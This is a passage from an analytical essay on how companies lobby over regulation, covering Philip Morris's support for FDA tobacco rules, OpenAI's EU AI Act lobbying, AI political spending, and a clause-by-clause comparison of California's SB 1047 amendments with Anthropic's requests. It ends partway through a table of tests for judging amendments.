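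McDaniel and Malone searched Philip Morris's internal papers using terms such as "FDA" and "regulatory strategy". In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, they concluded that the company supported regulation as part of a wider effort to repair its image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. The company also hoped to improve its position in lawsuits. According to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), a university summary of the research, the company designed polls that made the public appear to support its position. This is strong evidence that the company wanted to regain trust, but it can't exclude other reasons, because the search terms would mostly find documents about strategy.

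Competitors had a different explanation. Oneindia (2007) reported that some called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. Reynolds American, which made Camel, feared that limits on marketing would keep its market share small. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* put Philip Morris's share at 50.4% in late 2008, so the company had the most to gain from a law that made it harder for smokers to discover other brands.

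Philip Morris got national regulation and, according to its critics, protection for its existing products. Joel Nitzkin, who led a tobacco task force for a group of public health physicians, told PR Watch that the bill was a "big gift" to the company. He argued that it protected cigarettes already on sale and made it harder to introduce new products that might be less harmful. The financial analysts in Oneindia's report thought the bill might help Philip Morris introduce less harmful products. Both views could be right if a large company can afford the FDA's review and a small one can't.

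The company also accepted real limits. The law restricted labels such as "light" and "mild", as The Washington Times (2009) reported when President Barack Obama signed it. It also barred manufacturers from suggesting that FDA regulation made a product less harmful, which removed the most obvious way to use regulation to gain public trust.

Observers still disagree about how to interpret Philip Morris's support for FDA regulation of tobacco. *Thank You for Regulating (2014)*, a law review article, argues that the arrangement helped the company and harmed the FDA. It also cites the chief lobbyist of the American Lung Association, who was cynical at first but came to believe that the company had changed its aims. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded that the bill could strengthen Philip Morris's position but still supported it.

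The Campaign's position makes sense because a law can help the biggest company and protect the public at the same time. It matters whether Philip Morris's advantage came from the provisions that protected smokers. Advertising restrictions might have reduced smoking and also frozen market shares. If Nitzkin was right about the barrier to less harmful products, it would have helped the company and harmed smokers. The best evidence about the company's motives would have been its response to a bill that treated old and new products equally, but the bill it backed favored products already on sale.

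### Whether AI safety laws keep out new competitors

Critics of AI regulation fear a similar outcome, in which today's leading developers support safety laws that smaller companies can't afford to follow. Dickinson argues that rules written for a specific technology tend to entrench established companies, because those companies have a lot to gain from shaping the rules, while the public loses out but is too dispersed to organize. Dickinson would rather have courts apply existing general law, such as the law on fraud and injury, to AI.

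A safety law can burden small companies more than large ones because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A company needs lawyers, evaluators and auditors however many customers it has. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales, but 4% for one with $500 million. Kennard notes that if regulation also deters new companies from entering a market, existing companies have even more reason to lobby for it.

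Frontier AI already has high barriers to entry. Vipra and Korinek find that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one or a few producers can serve it more cheaply than many. This is because training a model costs far more than running it, and computing power and skilled staff are scarce. They warn that established companies may lobby to keep others out, but they also think that weak competition strengthens the case for regulating the most capable models, because customers can't easily punish a bad producer by leaving. Since a newcomer must spend enormous sums on training anyway, the cost of publishing a safety framework is unlikely to keep it out.

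Supporters of the current laws reply that small developers are exempt. In California, for instance, they fall below the thresholds for the heaviest duties. This is a strong answer for a startup, and it weakens the theory that large developers support such laws to burden small ones. Like the foreign producers in Kennard's model, an exempt startup pays nothing while the large companies' costs rise.

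The exemption helps a company just above the threshold less, because that company has to follow the same rules as competitors many times its size. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also points out that the frontier moves so fast that a threshold fixed today will later cover many more models, including those of smaller companies that may be unable to comply. A revenue test reduces this problem, because cheaper computing doesn't by itself push a small company over California's $500 million threshold.

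Thresholds can also miss dangerous models. Ball notes that many thresholds would have missed early "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from training done after the main training run. Ball prefers to regulate companies instead of individual models, so that the law covers everything a frontier developer does. That would cover the models that thresholds miss, but legislators would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

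How much a law protects established companies also depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety framework costs far less than an annual outside audit. If companies needed government approval before releasing a model, a newcomer could wait months while established competitors kept selling models that were already approved, much as Nitzkin feared for tobacco.

A leading developer that wanted protection from newcomers should therefore ask for low thresholds, few exemptions and approval before release. If it asks for a higher revenue threshold instead, it gives up some of that protection, unless the higher threshold would exempt it too.

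## Collecting the whole record of a company's position

To test a company's motives, an observer has to know what the company asked for, and companies make many requests outside public letters. A developer could praise a bill's audit requirement in a letter to a committee, then ask the governor's staff to remove it. The observer should therefore collect eight kinds of record, in the order below, before judging any of them.

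| Record | Where to find it | What it proves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to legislators and governors | Company websites, committee files, the sponsor's office | What the company asked for on a given date | Requests made in conversation |
| Positions in committee analyses | The legislature's page for the bill | How staff classified the company before one hearing | Conditions, and later changes of position |
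| Lobbying registrations and reports | State and federal disclosure databases | That the company paid people to lobby on the bill | Usually, which side it took |
| Agency comments | Regulations.gov or the agency's docket | The company's requests about a rule | Contacts before the proposal |
| Trade association letters | Association websites, committee files | What the association asked for | Which members agreed |
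| Political spending | Federal Election Commission and state filings | Who paid to help or defeat a candidate | Many donors to nonprofits, and the donor's reasons |
| Bill drafts the company wrote | Company websites, public records requests, leaks | What the company would write if it had a free hand | Whether legislators used the draft |
| Statements after enactment | Company websites, news reports, court filings | Whether the company still stands by its position | What it did before the vote |

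The observer should start with the company's letters because they list its own requests. The observer should enter each request separately, with its date, the version of the bill and the obligation it would change. Later records may confirm a request, contradict it or add a new one. The observer should also note searches that found nothing, since failing to find a letter doesn't prove that the company never wrote one.

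Lobbying reports help show what is missing from a company's record. In California, companies that employ lobbyists report every quarter which bills they lobbied on, and federal law requires similar reports. Neither report has to include the company's position, unlike the disclosures from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin that Butler and Miller used. But if a company reports lobbying on a bill and nobody can find a letter from it, the observer knows the file is missing some of the company's requests.

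Observers can use agency comments to check whether a company's position is consistent. For example, a company might tell a legislature that it welcomes outside audits and tell a federal agency that audits are premature. The bill and the agency's proposal may differ enough to justify both answers, so observers should compare the duties each would impose before calling this a contradiction.

Legislation or regulation that a company drafts itself can be the most revealing document, because the company chose every clause. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes a corporate official who spent about nine months preparing a 300-page regulation. The company gave it to the EPA before the agency had started its own process, and the official thought it had "a tremendous impact". Companies rarely publish such drafts, but some leak, as a draft federal bill by Anthropic did.

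A company's statements after a law is enacted are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the company risks little by praising the law once the vote is over. It is stronger evidence if the company sues to block the law, asks for amendments the following year or lobbies Congress to override it.

### What public letters miss

Wagner and colleagues provide the best measure of how much groups try to influence rules outside the comment period. They traced the ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollutants that Pierce discusses, from the first contacts with outside groups to revisions made years after the final rule.

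Before publishing a proposal, the EPA had an average of 178 contacts per rule with outside groups, about 170 of them with industry. Roughly half of the industry contacts were informal, such as meetings, calls and letters, and the rest were written exchanges connected with the EPA's formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine informal contacts per rule, and public interest groups averaged 0.7.

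During the comment period, industry filed an average of 35 comments per rule and public interest groups filed 2.4. Counting only comments would put industry's advantage at about 15 to 1, but its advantage in informal contacts before the rules were proposed was 120 to 1. Industry also commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half.

Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules that drew more industry comments also had more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

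The bargaining continued after the final rule. The EPA revised about 70% of the rules, an average of five times each, mostly without public comment. About 13% of the revisions had titles such as "stay" or "exemption", which suggests they gave companies relief. Formal challenges were more balanced. Wagner and colleagues found petitions or lawsuits against 20 rules. Industry alone challenged nine of them, public interest groups alone challenged four, and both challenged seven.

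The counts of contacts are more reliable than the measures of influence. The law students who classified the changes often disagreed, and their agreement score on one measure was 0.36, far below the benchmark of 0.75. Wagner and colleagues also couldn't separate large changes from small ones, and they assumed that industry was behind every change that weakened a rule. A contact isn't proof of influence either, since the EPA asked companies for much of the information.

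It is harder to find out whether private contact changes a proposal, because there is usually no earlier text to compare it with. Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* solved this by studying 19 transportation rules that began with an advance notice, a preliminary document in which an agency outlines its ideas and invites comments. Her team classified whether each agency then moved towards more or less regulation, and telephoned people who had commented on the notices to ask whether they had also communicated with officials off the record. Of the 126 who answered, 49 said they had.

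Commenters without such contact had an estimated 58% chance of seeing the agency move in the direction they wanted, compared with 82% for those with contact. The difference was larger for rules that agencies later withdrew (41 percentage points) than for those they completed (18 points), though only seven rules were withdrawn. If the same pattern holds in legislatures, private lobbying may matter most for bills that fail early.

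In Yackee's survey, 31% of the people who reported off-the-record contact came from businesses and 39% worked for state or federal government. This may not contradict the EPA study, because Yackee counted people rather than contacts, so a company that called fifty times counted the same as one that called once. The government share may also be high because state transportation departments have a large stake in transportation rules. The survey can't prove that the conversations caused the changes, because officials may have been more willing to talk to people they already agreed with.

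A large public file can also mislead readers about who is taking part. The Volcker rule, part of the 2010 US financial reforms, restricted banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds. Krawiec, in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, examined about 8,000 letters sent to a council of regulators before the agencies proposed the rule. Ordinary citizens sent nearly all of them, but 91% were versions of one form letter that public interest groups had promoted. The letters that citizens wrote themselves averaged 86 words and seldom discussed how to interpret the law, whereas trade associations' letters averaged about 4,000 words of detailed legal argument.

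The regulators also published logs of their meetings, though the law didn't require them to. Financial companies, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for 93% of the contacts in these logs. JPMorgan Chase alone appeared 27 times. Public interest groups, unions, researchers, the rule's two Senate sponsors and Paul Volcker, who devised it, appeared a total of 31 times.

These figures overstate the number of separate meetings, because Krawiec counted a meeting once for each organization that attended. One trade association's meeting with the SEC included 27 financial institutions. Some logs described the participants' arguments, while others recorded only that they had discussed the Volcker rule. Krawiec's study ends when the agencies published their proposal, so it measures the banks' access but not what they gained from it. More generally, meetings leave little text for researchers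 to compare with a rule (Libgober 2023).

Lobbying can continue after an agency has answered the comments. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews significant rules just before publication. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between 2005 and mid-2011. Outside groups lobbied the office on 126 of them. The researchers used software to compare the agency's draft with the published rule, and found that each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change in the text. Each additional meeting attended only by industry was associated with 2.3 points more. In one case, drug companies lobbied the office about a rule affecting an asthma drug, and one document asked for a delay. The published rule gave the drug another year.

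Haeder and Yackee found no clear effect from meetings attended only by public interest groups. But The Regulatory Review's *OIRA’s Impact on Rulemaking* notes that such groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases, so the study could easily have missed an effect. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* treats the findings as further evidence that White House review weakens regulation. The study can't show this by itself, because it measured how much text changed, not whether the rules became weaker.

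For a state AI bill, the governor's decision is the closest equivalent to White House review, so an observer who stops collecting documents at the legislature's final vote will miss this stage.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed what the company had privately asked European officials to change in the EU AI Act. The article drew on documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

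OpenAI's staff first met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that the law would treat general-purpose AI as "high risk". That category brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a precursor to ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself. In the same paper, OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk if their output could pass for a human's work. It argued that the law's separate requirement that companies label AI-generated content would be enough.

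OpenAI also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, and freedom to make safety updates without first going through a lengthy official assessment. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. It also contained an exemption that, according to Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now, largely met the company's wishes. He summarized OpenAI's paper as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

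Perrigo's documents show what OpenAI requested, but they don't prove that its requests changed the law, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the companies that build general-purpose systems. Comparing OpenAI's paper with Altman's speeches also requires care, because OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before he testified and its views may have changed. A company can also consistently support licensing the most powerful systems and lighter rules for GPT-3. Altman had also criticized the Act openly in May 2023.

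Even so, someone who knew only about the speeches would have missed OpenAI's objections to particular duties in the most comprehensive AI bill of the time. A call for "regulation" therefore adds little to a company's record unless the company names an obligation. OpenAI did name one it would accept, labeling AI-generated content, but labeling doesn't provide the traceability or human oversight that the high-risk category required.

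### Political spending on AI policy

Companies and their executives can also try to change who writes the laws. In the United States they can give to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, or to nonprofits, many of which don't disclose their donors. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to such groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

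Much of the money went to two rival networks. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with funding from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other OpenAI investors. It says it wants one national AI policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state rules and punishing the legislators who push them.

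Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future, and says it supports tighter regulation. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the group doesn't use the money on elections. The gift may still free other donors' money for campaigning.

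Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one unsuccessful candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state legislature.

Leading the Future was more cautious afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites further figures from Sledge's analysis in The Intercept, which show that the network had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 and reported $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

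Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it was a rival network and had an obvious interest in that interpretation.

Meta has its own political committees, including one for California elections, and says it wants to elect candidates who favor AI development over strict regulation. Committees that work on state elections often report to state agencies, so federal totals can miss a large part of a company's spending.

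Spending records show which candidates a donor wanted to help or defeat, but the ads may reveal little about why. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". An observer would have to look up each candidate's record on AI to work out what the donors wanted. The spending on Bores is easier to interpret because he had sponsored a specific law, although the $21.3 million includes money from both sides.

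### When a trade association's position counts as a member's

Companies join trade associations for many reasons, including tax, trade and access to officials. A member may disagree with an association's letter or have lost an internal argument about it. An observer should therefore attribute an association's position to a member only if there is evidence that the member endorsed it or helped campaign for it.

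A signature is the clearest evidence that a company endorses a position. A company also endorses a position if it repeats the same request in its own letter, and it takes part if it pays for the campaign or sends staff to argue for it. Meeting logs can help identify participants, as they did for the 27 institutions that joined the trade association's meeting on the Volcker rule. Without such evidence, the observer should record that the company belongs to an association that opposed the bill, and keep this separate from the company's own position. If the company publicly disagreed with the association before the vote, its own statement takes priority. Disagreement expressed only after the vote deserves much less weight.

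This rule could let a company leave its unpopular lobbying to an association. The danger is real, since Du and colleagues found that companies' letters were more effective when they resembled those of trade associations. An observer can reduce it by asking the company whether it agrees with the association and recording its answer or refusal to answer. An observer can also compare the association's positions across several bills. A company may overlook one of the association's letters, but if it keeps paying an association that fights every bill the company claims to support, it has chosen to fund that opposition.

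The same rule applies to political groups, except that donating to a group formed to influence AI policy is stronger evidence of a company's position than belonging to a general trade association. A company has few other reasons to donate to such a group, so it probably shares the group's main aim, though it may not support every candidate the group backs.

Observers should also record a company's donations separately from its executives' donations. Stan describes Leading the Future as backed by OpenAI, but Sledge names the company's president and investors as the funders. Brockman's donations and Amodei's $1 million are personal, while Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are the company's.

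## Comparing versions of a bill clause by clause: California's SB 1047

Once an observer has a company's requests, the observer can check what happened to each one in the bill's text. The comparison should be clause by clause because legislators often strengthen some duties and weaken others in the same round of amendments. Two companies can then both be truthful when they disagree about whether the bill got better or worse.

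The observer should therefore track individual obligations, as *Who Gets Heeded?* does for EPA rules. Fan and Yao studied 36 rulemakings and 70,075 comments on them. They used a language model to help split each proposed rule into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a monitoring duty, and match comments to the obligations they addressed. They then checked whether the final rule kept each obligation unchanged, reworded it, changed it in substance or dropped it. Obligations that appeared only in the final rule formed a fifth group. Seven rulemakings had no obligations to track, mostly because their documents created no new duties, so the results cover 12,243 proposed obligations from the other 29.

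The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. The pattern was much less clear within a single rulemaking, where the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for a much-discussed obligation as for the rest, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the data fit anything from a small disadvantage to a large advantage. Some rules may both attract more comments and change more, perhaps because they are controversial or the EPA drafted them badly, so the overall gap may not show that comments work.

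Commenters addressed only 5.6% of the obligations, and most of the revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. Whether the comments supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference. The EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, although some obligations had both, which makes the comparison less clear.

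Fan and Yao also tested whether software could distinguish rewording from real change by scoring how similar two passages were. They each read 150 pairs of passages without seeing the scores and judged whether a regulated company would behave differently under the final version. They agreed on 96% of the pairs. The software classified about half of the changes they considered substantive as rewording.

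In California's SB 1047, the sentence requiring developers to hire an outside auditor every year is the same in the July 2024 version and the final one, except that the starting year changes from 2028 to 2026. The two versions of the sentence would get an almost perfect similarity score, but the change would have made the duty begin two years earlier.

Comparing provisions by section number can also exaggerate how much a text has changed. When Fan and Yao required an obligation to stay in the same section of the regulations, the share of obligations that counted as substantively changed rose from 27.4% to 61.8%, because the EPA often renumbers provisions that it keeps. An observer should therefore match duties by what they require, and check whether a duty that seems to have disappeared has moved to another section or agency.

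### What changed in August 2024

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill required each developer to write a "safety and security protocol", its term for a safety framework.

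The comparison below starts with the July 3 version of SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), and ends with the final version, which the Assembly passed on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. It therefore includes the large package of amendments from the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-August and any later changes.

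Several groups had written to legislators by then. In May, a coalition objected to the bill's penalties, its focus on developers' liability and its effect on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, in a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association. Meta wrote in June that the bill required compliance with standards that didn't exist and put unrealistic duties on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent the committee's chair a "support if amended" letter, which proposed letting companies decide what their protocols contained but holding them liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. CalMatters reported a letter from Google and another from more than 130 startup founders who feared that developers could go to jail.

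| Obligation | July 3 version | Final version | Who had asked or complained in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm | Fines for any violation; court orders only over models that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat | Fines only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat; court orders without that condition | Anthropic asked for narrower enforcement; trade groups objected to the penalties |
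| New state agency | A Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No Division; an existing agency has its main powers, under a nine-member board | Anthropic |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as one factor | Anthropic; Meta complained about missing standards |
| False statements | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Yearly signed statement, with no mention of perjury | Anthropic; startup founders complained about jail |
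| Outside audits | Every year from 2028 | Every year from 2026, under binding state rules, with a public report | Anthropic had not asked for this |
| Fine-tuned models | A new covered model if fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations | The same, but only if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million | Anthropic; Meta complained about duties on open-source developers |

The academics CalMatters named took positions on the bill as a whole, so their views can't be matched to particular clauses. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Ion Stoica of Berkeley predicted that if it passed, foreign open-source models would overtake American ones within a year, a concern similar to Meta's.

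The enforcement row contains changes in both directions. Under the July version, the state could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones, even if nobody was harmed. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The final version kept the percentages but applied them only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

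The limit on court orders, however, disappeared. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, who worked for a group that backed the bill, explains that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the missing limit might have made little difference in practice. Still, someone who read only that legislators had ended enforcement before harm would have misunderstood the text.

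Although the amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division, Calvin lists three of its jobs that moved to California's existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The agency could set binding rules for auditors, whereas the Division could only have given them guidance. The amended bill also required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with sensitive passages removed, instead of sending them only to the state.

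The fine-tuning change was meant to help people who adapt an existing model by training it further, but it also altered the definition of a "covered model derivative", the bill's term for copies and modified versions that the original developer had to guard against. Under the bill's literal wording, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so the developer's duties might not have applied to it. This was probably a drafting mistake, since Calvin describes the change only as relief for people who fine-tune models.

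Smaller edits also mattered. The July version barred releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm, and the final version changed this wording to "will cause or materially enable". The final version also limited the duty to be able to shut a model down to models under the developer's control. This suited open-source developers, who can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Neither change was on Anthropic's list, so an observer who worked only from that list would have missed them.

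### The share of each company's requests that legislators granted

Anthropic's letter contained six main requests and nine that it called minor. The table below counts a request as granted if the final text contains its substance, and as partly granted if the text changed in the requested direction, but by less than Anthropic asked.

| Anthropic's request | Final version | Granted? |
|---|---|---|
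| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or unfollowed protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Fines need harm or an imminent threat, but court orders can address any violation | Partly |
| Count a protocol's quality when judging reasonable care | A clause does this | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the threshold | No Division, but the agency also issues guidance and binds auditors | Partly |
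| Drop the rule on uniform pricing | No such rule | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | The checks remain | No |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements or breaches of the protocol | Protection also covers reports of dangerous models | No |
| Demand less precise and reproducible testing plans | Details come due before release, not before training, but outsiders must be able to repeat the tests | Partly |
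| Let outsiders test a model before its formal assessment | An exemption covers evaluation | Yes |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | No mention of perjury | Yes |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from critical harms, and drop the catch-all category | Neither change | No |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years | Developers must publish it, and keep a copy for five years after the model leaves public use | Yes |
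| Remove whistleblower duties on contractors | Contractors need no reporting system of their own, but still can't punish staff who report | Partly |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million | Partly |
| Replace orders to delete a model with orders to secure it | No mention of either | Partly |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | No |

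On this count, legislators granted five of Anthropic's fifteen requests in full (33%), six in part and refused four. If a partial grant counts as half, Anthropic got 8 out of 15, or 53%, which is close to its own estimate in August that the bill was halfway between the original and its preferred version.

Other readers could reasonably get a different figure. Someone who cared only that the Frontier Model Division was gone would count that request as fully granted, raising the share of full grants to 40%. Someone else might give partial credit on military operations, because the final version exempted work for the federal government where the bill strictly conflicted with a contract. The count also treats every request as equally important. Dropping the uniform pricing rule counts twice as much as narrowing the state's power to fine developers, though the fines were much more central to the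 dispute.

A request's score can also depend on how large a change it seeks. Anthropic proposed a fine-tuning threshold of 10% of the original model's cost. For a model that cost $100 million, that equals the $10 million threshold in the final text. For a $1 billion model, it would have been $100 million, ten times the final threshold.

The other companies have no comparable figure. Google registered as "oppose unless amended", but the passage CalMatters quotes from its letter is a warning that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, not a request that legislators could grant or refuse. Meta registered "concerns". Some changes in the final text match its complaint about open source, including the fine-tuning threshold and the narrower shutdown duty, but we can't tell from a complaint what change would have been enough. The right entry for each company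 is a blank, because a zero would mean that legislators had refused everything the company asked for.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on August 21, after the main amendments, and argued for federal rules instead of state ones. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). If he was right, the letter contains no clause-level requests to count. OpenAI may have made some elsewhere, since it thanked Wiener for his staff's engagement with the company over several months.

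### Why a match doesn't prove influence

The committee amended the bill about three weeks after Anthropic's letter. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) presented the changes as legislators taking Anthropic's advice. In the same article, Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". Calvin credits industry, academic and open-source stakeholders without naming a company.

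The perjury clause shows how hard it is to credit a change in the bill to any one group. Anthropic wanted the clause removed, and the startup founders had attacked it loudly enough that Wiener publicly disputed their claim about jail. Legislators might have removed it to satisfy either of them, or because it was attracting more opposition than it was worth.

A bill's sponsor may also have had an idea before the company asked for it. Anthropic asked legislators to make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the final version does so. But the deleted wording shown in the July 3 document includes a list of factors for juries to consider, one of which was whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of comparable developers. The same three adjectives appear in the final clause on reasonable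 care. The bill's drafters had therefore written down the idea before Anthropic sent its letter. Anthropic may have persuaded them to bring it back, or they may have needed it once they chose the new standard.

In July, Wiener told an audience at the startup incubator Y Combinator that he would be open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, CalMatters reported. He could have been responding to Anthropic, to the founders in the room or to earlier complaints. Or he may have seen the Division as something he could trade away, like the agencies that Shapiro suspects of proposing more than they want.

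Some matches may also be coincidences, since the EPA revised about half of the obligations that drew little or no comment. Interpreting a match therefore starts with asking how likely the change would have been without the request.

Unusual details help show whether Anthropic influenced a clause. Few people would independently settle on $10 million as the cutoff for fine-tuning, a figure Anthropic named in its letter. Anthropic also suggested that the Government Operations Agency adjust the computing threshold and that protocols be kept for five years. All three details appear in the final version in some form. Together with the timing and Wiener's statement, they make it likely that Anthropic influenced those clauses. The evidence is weaker for the perjury penalties, which many people might independently oppose, and for the protocol-quality clause, even though both changes count as full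 grants.

Even an unusual detail isn't conclusive, because someone else could have proposed the same figure in a meeting, or Wiener's staff could have suggested it to Anthropic first. Wiener also had a political reason to name Anthropic, which weakens his statement as evidence. It was harder for other developers to call the bill unworkable if a leading developer's concerns had been met.

The count can also miss influence when amendments are linked. Legislators moved the audits forward by two years in the same month that they removed the Division, and they may have wanted private auditors to do some of the Division's work. If so, Anthropic's request to abolish the Division helped produce an earlier audit requirement that it hadn't asked for.

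### How positions moved, and the veto

In its July letter, Anthropic promised to support the bill only if legislators made all of its proposed changes. If they made only some, the company "may or may not" support it. On August 21, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). He added that the company wasn't certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

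In the letter, Amodei praised the duty to publish a protocol and be honest about it, and judged the cost of compliance to be manageable for companies like Anthropic. He repeated several objections from July, to the identity checks on cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. He also objected that the state could still seek court orders before any harm occurred, and raised a new concern that the binding rules for auditors created by the August amendments might draw audits away from the core safety issues. An observer should record the letter as a qualified favorable assessment, because calling it an endorsement or a refusal would leave out part of his position.

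OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of the same day. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of competitors such as China. No amendment to a state bill could meet the demand for a federal framework. Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill.

The trade groups acknowledged the amendments but stayed opposed. An August coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, conceded that legislators had dealt with perjury and the timing of training, but said they had left most of the core concerns untouched. The signatories of a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), another trade association, accepted that the bill's supporters had adopted several amendments in good faith. But they said no such changes could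 fix a bill that regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, which made clear that only a different bill would end their opposition.

Some Democrats in Congress reacted similarly. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged in an August 19 letter to the speaker of the Assembly that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but they still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design. In September, CCIA published a veto request in which a coalition described the improvements as confined to the edges of the bill. The AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta to promote open AI development, also favored a veto.

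Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to Foley (2024), a law firm. The August amendments had not changed the main test of coverage, which was more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs in both versions. Newsom then convened a working group to design a new framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53. The trade groups had asked for a veto, but in their letter NetChoice's signatories mainly objected to regulating model development at all, rather than to the choice of models.

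## Criteria for telling improvement from dilution

A bill can end up stronger after a company wins half its requests, or be ruined after the company wins only one. To tell which has happened, an observer can ask the eight questions below, the first four about the amendment and the last four about the company. The observer should keep the two sets of answers separate, because a company with selfish reasons can propose a good amendment, and one that fears the danger can propose a bad one.

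| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the change keep, narrow or remove the obligation? | The duty stays, or loses only what its purpose doesn't need | The duty goes, or covers fewer of the risks it was meant to reduce |
| 2. Does the company offer an equivalent? | Another binding duty deals with the same risk | Nothing, a voluntary promise or a law that doesn't exist yet |
| 3. Is there evidence that others can check? | Data or a worked example that bears on the clause | Assertion, or sources that don't bear on the clause |
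| 4. Can someone still find and punish a breach? | An outsider can discover it, and a penalty can follow | The duty remains on paper, but nobody can check or enforce it |
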